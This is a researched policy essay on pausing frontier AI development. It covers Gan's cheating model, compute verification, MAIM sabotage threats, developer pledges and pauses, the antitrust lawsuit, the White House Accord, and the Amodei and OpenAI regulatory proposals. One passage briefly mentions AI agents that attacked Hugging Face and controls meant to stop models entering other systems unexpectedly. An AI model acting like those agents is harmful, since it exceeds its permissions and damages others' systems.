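Gan probably assumes faster compute growth than the later part of Plan A would allow. He has compute growing fourfold a year, whereas Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says the plan has it growing by something like 25 to 100 per cent a year between 2034 and 2040. If compute grew by about 60 per cent a year and the catch-up time still started at 12 months, Gan's equations would put the failure date at roughly month 49 instead of month 18.9, still short of the five years Plan A needs.

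The model also assumes that losing the lead is a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the leader while the leader kept waiting, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, this breakout would not give the follower a decisive advantage, and the pause would be safer than the table suggests.

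### What inspectors could check, and how soon

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that governments could verify now or soon. These include how much compute a developer has, how much of it goes to training new models and how much to running existing ones, roughly where the chips are, and whether the developer has complied with safety tests. Compute is convenient to limit because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it.

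Verification methods differ in how soon they could be used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. In less than two years, engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor that would check what an existing chip is doing. But most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examined needed years of research. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 estimate for the system in Plan A is one to two years.

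It is easier to count chips than to verify what they are being used for. A pause would let a data centre keep answering customers' questions but not train a stronger model. One way to check this is to limit how much data can move between groups of chips, since answering questions needs little traffic and training a large model across many chips usually needs a lot. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording traffic and later rechecking random samples of it, to keep the extra work low. Other approaches, such as interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, don't depend on new technology.

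Training methods will also change. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, inspectors will have to watch more of them. If algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten concedes that rivals who don't trust each other could no longer make such a deal once university-sized hardware was enough to train a dangerous model, because too many places could hide the hardware.

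*Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, but also severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. It recommends research now to reduce cost and security concerns later. This fits Gan's result, where halving the cost of monitoring adds about a year to the example.

### The objection that checking costs too much

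Sceptics can accept all this and still think that no affordable inspection would be good enough. Chips outside the system are the obvious weakness. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A government deciding whether to trust the deal would want a firmer estimate.

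Supporters reply that the verification hardware is cheap. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, with another 0.1 to 1 per cent on the price of each new data centre. If he is even roughly right, equipment costs won't prevent a deal. Inspectors also don't need to find every chip, because a cheat has to consider the chance of getting caught by any means, including a defector's report.

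Inspection also reveals secrets that the inspecting side can use. These replies don't address that problem, and Gan leaves it out of his model. Plan A reduces it by making developers publish their research, because published research is no longer secret. But the rival would still learn where the important sites are and how well they are defended. Governments would also have to accept publication, and for the country in the lead that may be harder than admitting inspectors.

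### Would the victim destroy the cheat's compute?

Forethought compares the compute that builds up under Plan A to dry tinder. On the plan's figures, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

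Gan's windows last several months, so Forethought's worry is much more serious. If the cheating state needs only days, inspectors must detect the violation almost at once, and the other government has no time for a long debate. The cheating state may also copy its models elsewhere before it loses its data centres.

Under Plan A, each side can destroy the other's new compute if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that either would. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but under Plan A the victim of cheating must attack even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

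If the United States cheated, China would have a further reason to hesitate before starting the mutual destruction of compute. The plan gives China 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35 per cent. But the stored chips that would survive are divided as compute was before the deal, when China had 8 per cent and the United States 80. Mutual destruction would therefore leave China with one-tenth as much compute as the United States, instead of more than half. China would accept this only if its leaders still believed that a very fast race would probably be disastrous for everyone.

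Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions. It would also prevent an officer from deciding, as the commanders at Anzio did, that an apparent violation was an accident.

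Forethought also suggests that states stop building compute and let capability rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, since only growing compute shortens it. The disadvantages are that software is easier for a secret project to steal, and that systems that do more with less compute may think in ways people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with the compute freeze because governments could add compute later and would find it very hard to destroy what they had already built.

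### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could restrain each other without agreeing to pause. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, the others can sabotage its projects, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

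Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is attractive because it doesn't require states to negotiate a limit on AI development, admit inspectors or ratify an agreement. According to Longterm Wiki, supporters say that MAIM describes a situation that already exists, and that it could support later cooperation and verification.

The same source lists objections from the research organisations MIRI, RAND and IAPS. They doubt that states can observe each other's progress well enough, think the red lines are unclear, and worry about escalation. They also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but AI progress may consist of a better algorithm on a server that looks the same as before. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a project that was no threat if it acts on suspicion.

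Sabotage therefore also depends on detection. A government would have the same window to sabotage a rival's project as to respond to a restart under a treaty, and without inspectors it would usually know less. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, seems to account for part of this, since it also calls for more transparency, which brings its position closer to a treaty.

thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's threat to destroy compute as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A the sides would agree before a crisis on what counts as a violation, what the targets are and how to respond, which should reduce the chance that a limited attack turns into a war.

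A believable threat of sabotage could make a pause easier to keep. Suppose a cheat who is caught in Gan's example ends up with 0 instead of 1.0. The chance of detection then needs to be only 0.7/3.2, or about 22 per cent. The critical window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and the pause can hold until about month 30. But this assumes that the victim would carry out the threat, which Forethought doubts.

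### How dangerous each side thinks a race would be

Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A depends on both governments thinking the risk is large, even if they don't think destruction is inevitable. If racing is fairly safe, a pause gives up years of medical and economic progress and may leave China in a better position. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but fears that if the deal collapsed, China could gain a decisive advantage and a single dictator could end up ruling the world.

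In Gan's model, a more dangerous race doesn't always make a pause easier to keep. His main example uses fairly mild risks, but he also tries a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which full-speed development by one country has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. This gives a race between two countries an 80 per cent chance. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4.

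If the figure is 25 per cent rather than 75 per cent, the threat to restart works immediately, but avoiding a race is worth less. The two countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. A pause is therefore hard to sustain when governments are too frightened to restart, and also when they aren't frightened enough to pay for inspections.

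A victim of cheating will carry out a threat to destroy its rival's data centres, and lose its own, only if it thinks a race would be close to suicidal, whereas it will restart development only if it thinks it could survive a race. An agreement that prepared for both responses might deter cheating better than one that prepared for only one, because a potential cheat couldn't be sure how frightened its rival was.

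The leader could also begin without a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American research would also slow Chinese research, which relies heavily on it. Gan's simulations partly support this approach. In them, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race and 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research. The risk is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent, if both sides pause for a year.

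An agreement would let the leader pause for longer. It can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it, but a two-year pause by both sides would cut the risk to 7 per cent. Both figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79 per cent, so the pause would achieve little unless the follower also made its AI safer.

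A badly chosen domestic rule could make things worse. In Gan's simulations, a limit on monthly risk that looks sensible for one country raises the global figure from 80 to 97 per cent. This happens because the limit slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

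## Competing AI developers: pledges, accords and proposed limits

A government can slow its own AI developers without a treaty, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that did so. American developers had limited themselves, either individually or through a voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House. Several of their leaders also said publicly that the industry should slow down, and some customers sued the developers, alleging collusion.

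### What the developers compete for

Each leading developer wants the most capable models, because the company in front wins customers, investors and researchers from the others. A short delay can change which company leads. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

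AI developers' goals are less opposed than those of two states that claim the same province, since several companies can sell AI at a profit at the same time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want many companies to succeed and no single winner. The companies' goals could become more opposed if AI began to build its own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, because the first company to reach that point might gain a permanent lead.

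The developers share a fear of disaster and of what politicians might do after one. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to outlaw the most advanced AI.

Competition can spread caution without any agreement. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. The tactic probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and that companies can adopt without falling behind in the race.

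### How companies differ from states

Unlike states, companies are subject to a government that can enforce limits on them. Congress could impose the same limit on every American developer and punish violations, so each could comply without having to trust its rivals. But American companies have much less freedom than states to agree on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rival companies that unreasonably restrain trade, whereas no court could have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing to build fewer missiles.

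New rivals can also appear. An agreement between today's leading AI developers could leave out a foreign company or a start-up, whereas all three large navies signed in 1922. Suppose four equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is again its share of the total effort. With no limit, each spends 18.75. The table compares this with a cap of 5 that all four keep and one that only three keep.

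| | No cap | All four keep the cap | Three keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of each of the three | 6.25 | 20 | 7.9 |
| Expected payoff of the fourth | 6.25 | 20 | 37.5 |
| The fourth's chance of winning | 25% | 25% | 61% |
| Total effort | 75 | 20 | 38.7 |

The three developers that keep the cap still do slightly better than they would without one, but the fourth gets most of the benefit, and its chance of winning more than doubles. If the fourth is also the least careful, the agreement may make a disaster more likely even though total effort has almost halved.

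A law that covered all four would avoid this. Amodei prefers regulation for the same reason. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying it would reach "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### Promises and pauses by one company

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. Under the new version, it would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

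The original promise, like the spending cap, put a party that kept it alone at a disadvantage. The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals hold back, so it isn't reciprocal either. Nobody outside the company could enforce either version. Anthropic could change the policy when keeping it became inconvenient, and the main consequence would be harm to its reputation.

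Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless paused some of their work without an agreement.

| Pause | What stopped | The company's account of the cost |
|---|---|---|
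| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Release of its Mythos model | Probably "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | "A real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A "very substantial" delay |

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The article reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said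 that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the improvements weren't good enough by January.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

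Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company had a reason to be accurate.

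The costs are harder to judge because neither company has published a figure and each has reasons to stress them. A large cost makes a pause look sincere and supports the case for binding rivals, and a warning about costs in a prospectus protects the company against shareholder claims. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause.

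Still, pausing probably carries some competitive disadvantage, because rivals kept developing their models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company that pauses under those conditions can't tell whether it has slowed AI development overall or only its own work.

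### A call to slow down together

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries and their developers agree on common standards and limits, and that those countries then seek agreement with the rest of the world. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

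Within nine hours, the heads of three rivals had endorsed the essay. Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose AI business is SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them said how much his company would slow down, or when.

The one definite promise was to give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether a developer followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic made this promise, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI did too. According to thezvi, by December the developers had let evaluators in but had not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off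 between access and secrecy in arms inspections, although here a company chooses its own inspectors.

Those choices also raise questions about the evaluators' independence. According to The American Conservative, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator earning that much from a client may hesitate to embarrass it, although banks and manufacturers also pay for their own audits.

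### Is slowing down together illegal?

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed, mostly through the public exchange on 12 September, to slow AI development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States. They argue in the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

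AI developers' efforts also produce better products for their customers, so a cap that leaves every developer better off can leave customers worse off, much as a cartel does when it limits production to keep prices high. This objection doesn't apply to the contest, where effort benefits only the winner.

The companies' best reply is that a dangerous product can harm people who never bought it, and customers have no reason to count that harm when they choose a subscription. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains why a court might never consider this reply. Judges treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits, but they do weigh benefits and harms when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. Companies would therefore face less legal risk if they agreed to fund safety research together while each set its own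 timetable.

That advice removes much of what makes a conduct limit work. A judge checking for a cartel would look for the same clear terms, monitoring and expected response that help rivals keep a limit. The vague endorsements of 12 September are easier to defend in court because they contained no commitments.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, since companies may lawfully act alike if each decides alone. They point to a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government help. That fits a shared worry at least as well as a secret deal. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports remarks that may also interest the plaintiffs. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the three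 companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and shouldn't wait for an exemption from competition law. He compared this to airlines sharing safety lessons, which they can do without agreeing to cut flights.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit accept that each company may slow down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If the plaintiffs win, companies could still do both, but they could not agree that each would pause as long as the others did. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control safety.

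Congress could change this. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers discuss some safety matters. Kitson reports that senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would help companies warn each other, but it doesn't seem to cover an agreement to slow down.

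### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and set deadlines, which CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
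- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

None of these deadlines limits what a company may train or release, so a developer could meet all of them without slowing down. Meeting them could still prevent harm, since better controls might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. But anyone checking the deadlines will mostly learn whether an auditor and a committee exist, and the companies hire the auditors who judge whether the controls work. A company that misses a deadline may embarrass itself and annoy the administration, but it won't face a legal penalty.

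### Two proposals on one day

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November. Amodei's second essay on pacing calls for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.

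Amodei's law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. An agency could extend the wait.

This rule would slow development proportionally more as AI research sped up. Suppose a company can't start developing its next model until the wait for the last one ends. If development takes twelve months, a wait of about three months makes the cycle fifteen months. If AI cut development to one month, the cycle would take four months, and the company would produce three generations a year instead of twelve. However fast its AI worked, it could never produce more than about four a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would still allow about eight generations a year if development took one month. Amodei compares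 the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Companies could get around the proposed law. An agency would have to define a "much more capable" model, and a developer could make many small improvements that each fell short of the definition. It could also describe capability research as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that, under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company decides for itself which research counts as safety research. Under the proposed law, evaluators inside the company might be able to check how a developer classifies its research.

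Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability levels without safeguards to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't say what the levels should be.

Altman and Brockman propose something similar in their statement, with less detail about who would enforce it. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and those limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that this is a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

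One of those details is how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely pieces of text.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(100/150), or 4, and looks much more capable. Developers could make their scores comparable by using the same text and measuring uncertainty per character.

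A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model more capable. Developers train models further after pretraining, which can make them much better at long tasks without making them better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could shift competition to that later training, as the limit on missile launchers shifted it to warheads. The agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests.

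| | Conduct it limits | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September evaluator pledges | None directly, though evaluators check the company's own rules | Evaluators that the company admits | Reputation |
| White House Accord | Operating without agreed internal controls | An auditor and a board committee | Reputation and political goodwill |
| Amodei's proposed law | Unsafe training or use, and rapid self-improvement | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A regulator can block the model, and victims can still sue |
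| OpenAI's proposed standards | Passing a capability threshold without proven safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. After the September essay, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their calls would look like a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could shut it down.

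The companies did part of what Sacks asked. OpenAI paused training that month, and Anthropic later postponed pretraining. Both delays were short, and neither company let outsiders judge them, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to delay its own next model.

In response to worries about smaller companies, Amodei says the law would exempt them. That exemption would protect a start-up that builds products on existing models, but not one that hopes to build frontier models. If a company needed evaluators on the scale of Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, it would pay about $200 million a year. That is about 0.25% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares in November, but it would be a serious obstacle for a new competitor. A law could reduce the problem by making the government pay for the tests.

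The waiting period, on the other hand, would hold back the leader most, because the company with the strongest model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. This fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic designed the whole proposal to protect incumbents. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing over AI rules in public and are already suspicious of the industry.

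### Would they be strict enough?

Other critics think the proposals would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but a company that has invested so much in continuing is badly placed to make that judgement alone.

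thezvi supports most of the proposed law but doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and kept its own policy alongside it. A report is useful when its authors are trying to find problems, and much less so when they only want to satisfy a regulator. The power to block a model would make the law stricter, provided that regulators understood the model well enough to use it.

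### Developers the rules would not reach

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow down. He says their lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by three months and Chinese developers lost no time, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. The lead would shrink more slowly if, as Kokotajlo argues, slower American research also slows Chinese research.

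Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against model theft. These measures would give American developers more time to be careful, but they also make a later agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance.

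Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover. The American Conservative notes that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention open-source models, although they may become the strongest long-term competition for companies such as Anthropic. A regulator could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. But once a developer anywhere has published them, no one can recall every copy, and the regulator can't enforce a 90-day wait on people it can't identify.
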